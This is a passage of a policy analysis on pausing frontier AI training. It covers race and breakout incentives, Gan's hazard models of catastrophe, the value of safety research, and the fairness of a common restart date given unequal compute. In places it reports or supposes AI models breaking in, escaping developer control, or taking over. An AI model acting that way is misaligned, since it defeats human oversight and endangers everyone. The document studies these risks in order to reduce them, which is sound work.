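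Governments can stop the unravelling by continuing sanctions after the pause ends. If sanctions last for 12 months after the restart date, a country that breaks out on the last day still expects punishment worth 24, so breaking out is never worthwhile and the unravelling has no point from which to start. With these numbers, ten extra months are just enough. Four extra months would shorten the final period in which breaking out is worthwhile from ten months to six, but the pause could still unravel from there.

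Such sanctions might be hard to keep up. Once everyone is training again, governments may be reluctant to lose trade by punishing something that is no longer forbidden. The agreement could help by setting the penalty in advance, such as denying new chips to any country that restarted early.

If a pause ends when a condition is met, the parties don't know which month will be the last, so they can't reason backward from it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that they find the condition met. However long the pause has lasted, they expect another 20 months, and the expected punishment stays at 40, twice the value of a head start. This deterrent weakens if they can tell that the condition will soon be met. For example, if the last required safety test will take three months and everyone expects it to succeed, the pause has a known end again. Penalties that outlast the pause would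 therefore be useful even when the agreement sets no end date.

### More projects able to move fast

In both Gan's agreement and the end-date example, each country worries about one rival, but after a long pause there may be many more. Forethought argues that as compute accumulates under Plan A, more companies and countries will have enough chips and software to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. A single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to start one first.

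The number of possible dangerous projects could grow quickly as the world's stock of compute grows. Suppose each project needs a tenth of the compute that exists when the pause begins. At most ten projects could have that much at first. Once the stock has grown a hundredfold, each would need only a thousandth of it, so there could be up to a thousand. The real number would be far lower, because a few owners are likely to hold most of the chips and some owners will lack the skill or the wish to try.

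But even a modest increase matters. If each capable project had a 2 percent chance of breaking out in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breakout that year would be 6 percent with three projects and 45 percent with thirty. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, since one suspected breakout could set off several more.

Having more projects also makes restraint harder to organise after the restart. Two companies can watch each other and threaten to race if the other does. With thirty, each may suspect that another is already racing, and inspectors have many more places to check. Shared algorithms could leave the leading projects with very little advantage over the rest, which would reduce the reward for moving first. But if an intelligence explosion takes only days, a lead of a few days may be enough.

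The number of projects able to race when the pause ends depends on what the pause allows. If it freezes chips and research, the number would stay roughly the same, apart from projects that catch up using hardware they already have. If chips and research can keep growing, latecomers can join more easily, even if the original rivals have learned to trust each other.

### The case that a race is not inevitable

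Many people who expect a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a great-power war, lead to a loss of control over the AI, or undermine liberal democracy. A government that puts survival first would have good reason to avoid that race.

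Their disagreement with Gan's example is about whether an unanswered breakout is worth more than mutual restraint. Gan values breakout at 3.2 and restraint at 2.5, partly by assuming that a country advancing alone has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 34 percent or more, and everything else stayed the same, breakout would be worth no more than restraint. Inspections would then be needed mainly to reassure each country that the other was holding back, and a lasting agreement would be much easier.

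Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when holding back would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the benefit from winning safely.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefit, these thresholds would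 fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues find that both states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, as they might be after a pause. But a clear lead does not make a mutual pause easy either. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, it is more willing to pause. The follower, however, keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

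Optimists argue that governments and the public increasingly take the danger from AI seriously. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how much strategic advantage a government would give up to avoid the danger. A government may also believe that its own developers are more careful than others.

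Adding danger can change the outcome in other race models too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, extends a model of competition between states to include risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. After a simultaneous restart, cooperation may depend on whether governments see the danger in the same way, because a state that expects its rival to dismiss the risk may race even if it takes the risk seriously itself.

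## Does faster progress after a pause make catastrophe more likely?

Faster progress can make AI more or less dangerous depending on where the danger comes from, although people who worry about a compute overhang usually assume it makes AI more dangerous. Faster progress does increase the danger if the problem is building each system before anyone understands the last one. But if the danger comes mainly from having powerful, poorly understood systems in use, moving quickly to safer ones shortens the time people are exposed to it.

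### State hazard and step hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan puts both kinds of danger into one equation. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, *λ*, is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the best model, d*F*/d*t* is how fast that capability is rising, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

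*h*(*F*) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability *F* in use. It accumulates even if nobody trains a new model. *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t* is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It stops during a pause. Other writers call it transition risk, a term that *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each increase of about 0.69 in safety knowledge, *S*, halves both hazards.

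The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over all the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan again uses the 18-month scenario that ends when AI outperforms top human experts. The AI Futures Project estimates a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over that period, which corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that the danger rises steeply with capability. About three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

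### A pause that teaches nothing

To separate the effect of speed from the effect of safety research, suppose that safety research achieves nothing at any point. A pause then changes the cumulative hazard by

Δ*H* = *D* × *h*(*F*) − ∫ *h*(*f*) × *s*(*f*) d*f*

where *D* is the length of the pause and *F* is the capability at which developers stopped. For each higher level *f*, *s*(*f*) is the time they save, per unit of capability, by crossing it faster than they would have without a pause. The first term is the exposure that waiting adds, and the second is the exposure that faster progress saves afterwards. Step hazard drops out because developers cover the same range of capability either way.

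As in the earlier calculation, developers cross the first capability levels after a 12-month pause twice as fast as they would have without it. By the end they are only about 35 percent faster, because without the pause they would also have gained compute along the way.

A year-long pause at the start of the 18 months lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 points, from 75 to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything during it. The model in use during the pause is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the year adds only 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. Moving faster through the later, much more dangerous levels subtracts 0.201.

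A later pause is worse because the model in use while everybody waits is more dangerous. A pause that starts at month 12.8 adds as much exposure as it saves, and any later pause raises the risk. Starting at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. If the state hazard were the same at every capability level, any pause would raise the risk, because it would lengthen the whole period and every month would be equally dangerous. A pause at the start also helps less if AI advances more slowly to begin with. When Gan stretches the 18 months to 36, such a pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points.

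After a five-year pause at the start, developers would make all 18 months of progress in about one month, and the equation implies that the risk would fall to about 59 percent. The largest overhang would therefore be the safest, the opposite of what critics of a pause expect.

This is partly because the scenario leaves out any danger after AI outperforms top experts. Gan argues that an AI this capable, if people still controlled it, might help make its successors safe. Moving through the dangerous range quickly is an advantage only if AI beyond that range is safer.

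### If the danger rises faster than speed

The other reason is that Gan assumes step hazard is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months needed to make the same progress, so the total hazard stays the same. Gan acknowledges that if the hazard rose more than proportionally, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk.

Suppose instead that the step hazard per month is *k* × *v*^*p*, where *v* is the speed of progress. Crossing a capability gain of Δ*F* takes Δ*F*/*v* months, so the total step hazard is

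*k* × *v*^*p* × Δ*F*/*v* = *k* × Δ*F* × *v*^(*p*−1)

If *p* is 1, the total danger from a given capability gain doesn't depend on speed, and Gan's result holds. If *p* is 2, that danger is proportional to speed, so going ten times as fast makes it ten times as large. If *p* is less than 1, going faster reduces it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) derive this relationship for technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They note that the case where *p* is 1 matches the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, so trying ten of them in a year carries the same total risk as trying them over a decade.

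Gan does not calculate the scenario for other exponents, so the table does this using the same equations. It keeps the risk without a pause at 75 percent and again assumes that nobody learns anything about safety.

| Exponent *p* | Risk with a one-year pause at the start | Risk with a five-year pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 32% |
| 1 (Gan) | 70% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 94% |
| 2 | 78% | over 99% |

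A one-year pause raises the risk if *p* is above about 1.6. For a five-year pause, the threshold is only about 1.2 because the speed-up is much larger. This threshold would be lower still if state hazard made up less than half of the danger, since there would be less state hazard for faster progress to reduce. A small departure from Gan's assumption therefore hardly matters after a short pause, but it can reverse the result after a long one.

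### Is the exponent above one?

Nobody has measured *p*, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. The main reason to expect *p* to be above 1 is that some checking takes calendar time. People find faults in a model by using it for months, and governments need time to write rules and train inspectors. If new models come out every few weeks, developers build each one before learning much from the last.

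Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments in early 2026 is a small example of how faster progress can make each step more dangerous. At half the pace, staff might have caught more of the environments' faults before training began.

This example also suggests that a single exponent is too simple. Extra speed may add little danger per step while checking keeps up with development, but the danger may rise sharply once development gets ahead. Fudenberg and Koh assume something similar in their model of two pacing firms, where disaster is possible only when a firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A restart at twice the normal speed might then be harmless, while one at 20 times the normal speed might not be.

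Faster progress could also be less dangerous than this if one precaution covers many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every biological experiment under way. If the experiments happen together, society needs one period of monitoring instead of several. Safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself offers no such saving. AI safety probably involves both kinds of precaution, since a good monitoring program can cover many models, but evaluators still have to test each new model separately.

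A government might also respond to faster progress by becoming more careful. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption. Once a well-informed planner is already doing so, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as *p* is below

1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1)

where *β* measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the hazard, and *γ*, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the threshold is 3, so speed would reduce risk even if the hazard grew with the square of speed. But this assumes that the planner tightens safety as soon as progress accelerates. After a simultaneous restart, several governments would have to do that at once, possibly within weeks, while each feared falling behind.

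Companies' choices may also change how faster progress affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether those extra resources raise or lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives depends on the size of the market, and the effect reverses at a critical size. An overhang similarly gives every developer more resources, so its effect on safety may depend partly on how many developers are competing.

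### The general case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a broader argument against slowing down, which assumes that the risk of catastrophe at any moment depends only on the level of technology. If technology eventually becomes safe, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at the dangerous levels before that point. If it never becomes safe, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, so faster progress makes no difference to the total risk.

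This argument fails if safety improves with time instead of with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. The divisor might represent laws and institutions that improve at a pace nobody can speed up. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard stays finite and people may survive. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

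A restart after a long pause might resemble either case. If governments used the pause to build the institutions they need, the divisor is already larger when progress resumes. If they didn't, they face faster progress with the same institutions as before.

In their 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may easily be high. The commentary site 2PM reads the paper as showing that slowing down usually raises the danger. According to a passage 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), however, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

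In the equations above, the safest speed then lies between zero and the fastest possible. Each unit of capability gain carries a state hazard of *h*/*v* and a step hazard of *k* × *v*^(*p*−1). When *p* is 2, their sum is smallest at a speed of √(*h*/*k*), where the two hazards are equal. Going ten times faster or ten times slower than that makes the total about five times as large. An overhang is therefore more worrying if AI was already advancing at or above the safest speed before the pause. If it was advancing more slowly, some of the extra speed would reduce the total hazard.

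### What safety research adds

The analysis so far assumes that nobody learns anything during the pause. But supporters of a pause want the time mainly for safety research, which in Gan's scenario affects the likelihood of catastrophe far more than the speed of progress does.

Suppose companies keep serving customers but move the half of their compute that normally goes to capability research into safety research, raising safety's share from 5 to 55 percent. Because returns diminish, safety knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast as usual. Even so, if a 12-month pause of this kind happens near the start and capability research then returns to its full share of compute, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent instead of 75. Restarting capability research with a smaller share would reduce the risk further.

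The simplest pause, in which all compute goes to serving customers, reduces the risk much less. In the scenario, companies still learn about safety at half the usual rate, for example by studying the models already in use. Even when the pause starts at the best moment, the risk falls by only 12 percentage points, to about 63 percent.

These results depend on a judgment about how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project thinks that a system of mandatory safety assessments could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause with ordinary safety research, and infers that each month of such research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the actual rate. If research is half as productive as Gan infers, the pause with extra safety research leaves a risk of about 40 percent instead of 20. If it is a quarter as productive,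 the risk is about 54 percent.

Safety research could also outweigh some danger from speed. If *p* were 2, a one-year pause at the start would raise the later step hazard by about 42 percent, but a year of the expanded safety research, at the productivity Gan assumes, would remove about 89 percent of all later hazard.

For a five-year pause, the comparison is harder to trust. With *p* at 2, faster progress would make the step hazard about 14 times as large. In Gan's equation, five years of expanded research would more than offset that increase, dividing all later hazard by about 70,000. But this assumes that researchers studying the same old models can keep removing the same fraction of the danger every month. They would probably run out of useful things to learn long before the pause ended, while the overhang kept growing.

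### Pausing earlier or later

Some researchers think safety work is most valuable when done on the newest models. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once developers have built AGI but not yet released it, researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety progress at that stage to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and much slower after that. This pattern favours building AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

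If Bostrom is right about this pattern, most of the safety gains from a long pause come near the beginning, while chips and methods keep accumulating. At some point, another month of pause would do more to speed up progress after the restart than to improve anyone's understanding of the models.

However, Bostrom arrives at short pauses partly because he counts only the interests of people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. In the simplest version of his analysis, building it right away would raise their life expectancy unless it had a more than 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who also cared about future generations, or who doubted the medical benefits, would accept longer delays in return for safety.

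Gan tests how much better a later pause could be, using a 12-month pause with extra safety research, after which development follows its original path.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the 18 months | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
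| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better models before pausing helps noticeably only if they make research more productive and early lessons lose much of their value, and even then the gain is about three points. A steeper rise in productivity, such as the burst that Bostrom expects, could make waiting more worthwhile. But a late pause is also riskier, because if the research achieves little, people will have lived with a more dangerous model for the year.

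This risk is largest at the end of the range. Even with the safety knowledge that companies gain at full speed, using the final model in Gan's scenario for one month would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. With no safety knowledge, the chance would be about 94 percent. Plan A would pause with AIs at roughly that level of capability, so it depends on years of slower development having made those AIs much safer first. Developers could also reduce the danger by studying the newest model in a tightly controlled setting, which the equation doesn't distinguish from ordinary use.

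### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is a compute or algorithm overhang, which could lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. The world would also have had no chance to learn from and adapt to the weaker AI systems that developers would otherwise have built. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

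The missing experience with weaker systems is one way *p* could rise above 1. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 were serious, but people could contain them and learn from them. If capabilities rose too quickly after a restart, people might get fewer such warnings or have no time to act on them.

Several of Bostrom's other items would add to the danger during the pause. The world would still face threats from existing AI, and from other sources such as new diseases, that more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. An exemption for national security could push development into military projects, with less outside scrutiny. Work might also move to secret programmes or to less careful countries. Gan's equation leaves out dangers other than AI and assumes that companies obey the pause, so all of these would raise the danger of waiting above the 0.0282 in the scenario.

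Bostrom also describes political harms that might outlast the pause. If governments pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, and then an overhang would never matter, but nobody would get the benefits of advanced AI.

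Bostrom gives no probabilities for these risks, and some of them can't both happen. For example, a government can't both lift the pause too suddenly and keep it for ever. An agreement could address some of the risks, for example by covering military projects. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, such as bringing more money to safety research.

### How likely catastrophe was to begin with

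Forethought points out that the harm from an overhang depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. If the intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make the outcome much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented such an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, an overhang that removed the shortage could raise the risk dramatically.

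The size of the benefit also depends on the starting risk. In a version of Gan's calculation where the risk without a pause is 99.6 percent, the year-long pause in which no one learns anything lowers it by only 0.46 percentage points. If the risk were 10 percent and all the hazards were proportionally smaller, the same pause would lower it by about 1.2 points. The starting risk doesn't affect whether this pause helps or harms, as long as the pause changes only the speed of an explosion that would have happened anyway. That condition fails in Forethought's second case, where the pause causes the explosion.

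Experts disagree widely about the starting risk. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent is at the high end. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, so they are only roughly comparable.

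The starting risk also affects how reliable a pause would have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause halves the cumulative hazard if it ends in an orderly way, but makes it ten times as large if it collapses into a race with a large overhang. The last column shows the highest chance of collapse at which the pause would still reduce the overall risk.

| Risk without a pause | Risk if the pause ends well | Risk if it collapses | Highest acceptable chance of collapse |
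|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 65% | 8% |
| 25% | 13% | 94% | 14% |
| 75% | 50% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | nearly 100% | 90% |

Somebody who initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent should therefore demand a very reliable agreement, or one that leaves little overhang. At 75 percent, they could accept a 50 percent chance that the agreement collapses, which is close to the AI Futures Project forecaster's estimate for an international slowdown over ten years. People who agree about how chips accumulate and how fast AI would advance after a pause may still disagree about pausing because they started with different estimates of the danger.

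## Is it fairer or safer for everyone to restart on the same day?

A common restart date gives every government the legal right to resume training at the same time, which probably makes it easier to agree on than a timetable that makes some countries wait for others. It is harder to defend on safety grounds, because no country can learn from another's restart before its own. The right to train is much more useful to a country with many chips than to one with few, so the fairness of a common date depends on who owns the chips when it arrives.

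### The case for a common date

International law treats states as formally equal, a founding principle of the United Nations Charter. A treaty that let the United States resume frontier training in January and China in July would need a reason for the difference that China could accept, which a common date would make unnecessary. This argument is inferred from general treaty practice.

A common date also means that no treaty officially gives anyone a head start. In Gan's models, much of the pressure to race comes from the prize for arriving first, and a staggered restart would give some competitors a better chance of winning it. This argument is also a reconstruction, but Plan A makes a related one about power. The AI Futures Project fears that, even if superintelligence did what its developers wanted, a tiny group of people would control the only superintelligent AIs for some months and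 could use them to take over the world. It wants companies in several countries to advance together so that no single company or government is far ahead, and letting one country restart early would work against that.

Countries might be more willing to join an agreement, and less inclined to leave it early, if everyone restarts on the same date. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a critic, says that a country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader has. If so, the leader is the one that needs persuading, and it would be unlikely to accept a timetable that let the follower restart first. The follower would also object to restarting second, because it joined partly to avoid falling further behind. Only a common date avoids both objections, though neither the author nor the critic draws this conclusion.

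Judging by how inspectors would probably work, they would also find a common date easier to enforce. Before that date, any frontier training run would break the agreement. Under a staggered restart, some runs would be legal, so inspectors would have to work out whose each one was. That could be difficult when companies operate in many countries and rent data centres to each other. A company whose own country had to wait might train its model on chips in a country that had already restarted.

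Finally, a common date means nobody has to decide who goes first. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, explains that this decision would be hard because no neutral body exists to examine rival powers' evidence that their next models are safe. A national regulator can examine a company's evidence without passing secrets to the company's competitors. But if the United States had to show its evidence to an international panel with Chinese staff, it would expect its algorithms to leak and speed up any secret projects.

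Governments would also have trouble agreeing on which country could most safely go first. In an example from Carlsmith, a country believes superintelligence would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction if it built the technology itself and a 60 percent risk if its rival did. If both countries think this way, each can sincerely propose itself as the safer one to go first.

Voting might not help. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that any decision procedure the United States would accept is likely to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. If the treaty sets a date, governments only have to argue about it once, before they sign. But the date will then arrive whether or not AI is safe enough, which is one reason Carlsmith would prefer a different system.

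### The case against

Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress on safety and then the race resumes as before. He would keep some restraint in place at every stage of AI development. Developers would have to show that the next stage was safe enough before starting it, and governments would adjust the standard if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up. A date that lifted all the limits at once would be the opposite of what he recommends, though he isn't writing specifically about common restart dates.

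The more specific objections below are reconstructions. One is that evaluators would have too much to do. Plan A expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. Suppose 30 of them each finish a new model soon after the restart, a thorough evaluation takes one team two months, and there are five qualified teams. Testing all the models would take a year. If the models arrived evenly over the year instead, the teams could just about keep up. Companies in a race are unlikely to wait a year for their results unless the law makes them.

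Another objection is that nobody could learn from an earlier restart. Suppose a popular new training method has a hidden fault that makes every model trained with it eventually escape its developer's control, and that one escape in ten is uncontainable. If one developer tries the method first, there is a 10 percent chance of an uncontainable escape. Otherwise, everyone else learns about the fault and can avoid it. If 30 developers try it together, the chance of at least one uncontainable escape is 96 percent, assuming the escapes are independent.

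The 96 percent figure is too high because it treats escapes as fully independent. In reality, people who can contain one escape are more likely to be able to contain another of the same kind. But Plan A has companies publish their research, which makes it more likely that many of them would use the same faulty method.

Failures that people could handle one at a time might be dangerous together. After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could each assign staff to their own incidents, and outside investigators had only a few cases to study. If 20 developers had similar incidents in the same month, they would compete for investigators and security specialists. Governments might also struggle to tell a series of accidents from a deliberate attack.

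### Equal permission and equal ability

The naval treaties show that an equal right to build can do little for a country with less industry. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships and battlecruisers for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Many Japanese officers resented this ratio, and Japan left the treaty after failing to win equality. From 1937 Japan and everyone else could build as many battleships as they liked. By the end of 1944 the United States had completed ten new battleships and Japan two, a worse ratio for Japan than the treaty's three to five.

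AI chips are also very unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, and was 78 percent for the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, according to the report, but many are weaker models. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expects the American share of global computing power to reach 80 percent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

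Forethought puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. Parrack, who wrote its analysis, argues that this matters more than the American lead in AI models, which is only a few months and could be largely erased if China stole or copied them. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy or armed forces.

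China's share is uncertain because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. If the highest figure is right, China has nearly 50% more compute than the median implies.

National totals are also a poor guide to how large a model a country can train, because a training run needs chips that one developer controls. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as American companies moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. But if past trends continued, one frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030. China may also have trouble bringing its chips together.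 Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Who gains from a short pause or a long one

Suppose training stops for one year, each country's share of compute stays the same, and everyone restarts on the same day. Chinese developers who were a few months behind could catch up during that year if the rules still let them train models as capable as the best existing ones. The United States would then lose its lead in models but keep its lead in chips.

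The leading American company would probably regain some of its lead in models soon after the restart. Parrack estimates that it has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the two companies restarted with equally capable models and kept these speeds, the American one would be nearly six months ahead again after a year. The gap would be smaller if the Chinese company could copy the American one's work. In Gan's example, copying accounts for most of a follower's progress.

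Export controls could make a short pause favour the United States even more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. If controls continued during the pause, China's share of the world's compute might fall before the restart.

Plan A would produce a very different distribution. Forethought quotes the plan's assumed shares before the deal and in 2040. The last row below combines those shares with the plan's forecast that the world's compute will grow roughly 10,000-fold over the decade.

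| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Share in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Growth in own compute | about 4,400 × | 25,000 × | 37,500 × |

The American compute advantage over China falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1. With Gan's exponent of 0.5 for the effect of compute on research speed, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, while 1.75 times the compute makes it only 1.3 times as fast. Plan A also makes companies publish their algorithms, so the United States would have little or no advantage in methods. A common restart date in 2040 would therefore suit China much better than one after a short pause.

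China might even have the largest single project. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that American compute is divided among many companies, so China could catch up by concentrating its own. Suppose four American companies each have a quarter of the American total and China puts all its compute into one project. Each American company would have 2.5 times as much compute as the Chinese project before the deal, but by 2040 the Chinese project would have 2.3 times as much as each American company. It would still be ahead with only two thirds of China's compute, the share that China concentrates in the group's earlier scenario.

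Other countries gain the most in this example, but they would split their 45 percent among themselves, and some might have to pool their chips to compete. Absolute growth also matters. By 2040, China would have 2,500 times as much compute as the United States had before the deal, and many smaller countries would have enough to do things no company can do today.

These shares are assumptions made for a scenario. Some of the shift towards China might happen without any agreement. Europe 2031 predicts that by 2031 China will have around 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States about 11 percent. That would leave the United States with 69 percent, which is well below the 80 percent that Plan A assumes at the start but about twice what it assumes for 2040.

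### Would it strengthen China, or preserve the American lead?

Besides the growing stock of compute, Forethought's other big worry about Plan A is that it would strengthen China. If the deal collapsed into an open race, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today, and its industrial strength might then make it dominant. Forethought thinks this could end with one dictator ruling the world. It still considers the objection far from decisive, because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk from a stronger China. It would like to see versions of the plan that do more to keep the present balance of power.

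Others also want to keep the American advantage. Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028 and prefers the one in which the United States has protected its lead in compute and democracies set the rules for AI. It thinks this would also give the best chance of cooperating with China on safety. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) similarly argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American technological lead, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

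These concerns are mainly about what happens during a pause. If chips and algorithms have spread by 2040, China will be stronger whether or not everyone restarts together. Letting the United States restart first could offset some of that change, but China would have little reason to sign an agreement that allowed this. Carlsmith notes that a pause could in principle keep everyone in their current position. He thinks that in practice it might give authoritarian countries time to catch up, and that a system for approving new models might also require the leading country to share the methods that keep it ahead.

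The opposite complaint is that a common date preserves existing leads. Chinese negotiators might make this complaint about a short pause. With a tenth of the American compute, China would be agreeing to restart a race in which its main rival had a large advantage, and export controls might prevent it from catching up. It could reasonably ask for more chips, or for a pause long enough to build them, before accepting a common date as fair.

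Chinese leaders might see less need for such concessions if they expect to catch up anyway. According to the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, they probably don't believe they are losing. It estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead and notes that China leads in electricity, power equipment and industrial robots. Those strengths would matter more after a long pause, because countries would have had time to build power stations and factories.

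### Countries with almost no compute

A restart date would give most countries a right they cannot use, though people everywhere would share the danger if the restart went wrong. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, counts only 32 countries with data centres powerful enough for advanced AI development. More than 150 countries have none, and Africa and South America have almost none. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

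The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known agreement between such unequal parties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the treaty accepts only these five as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that have the technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

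Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only five members as nuclear-weapon states, so a treaty can succeed without treating all its members equally. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, although the five still had their weapons. But India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Many members without nuclear weapons still complain that the five have not kept their promise to disarm.

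A common restart date would be fairer on paper than the nuclear treaty, because it would create no permanent class of countries with rights that others lack. But the treaty offers most of its members something they can use. Similarly, a government with no data centres might care more about cheap access to existing AI, or a say in when training resumes, than about the right to train frontier models itself.

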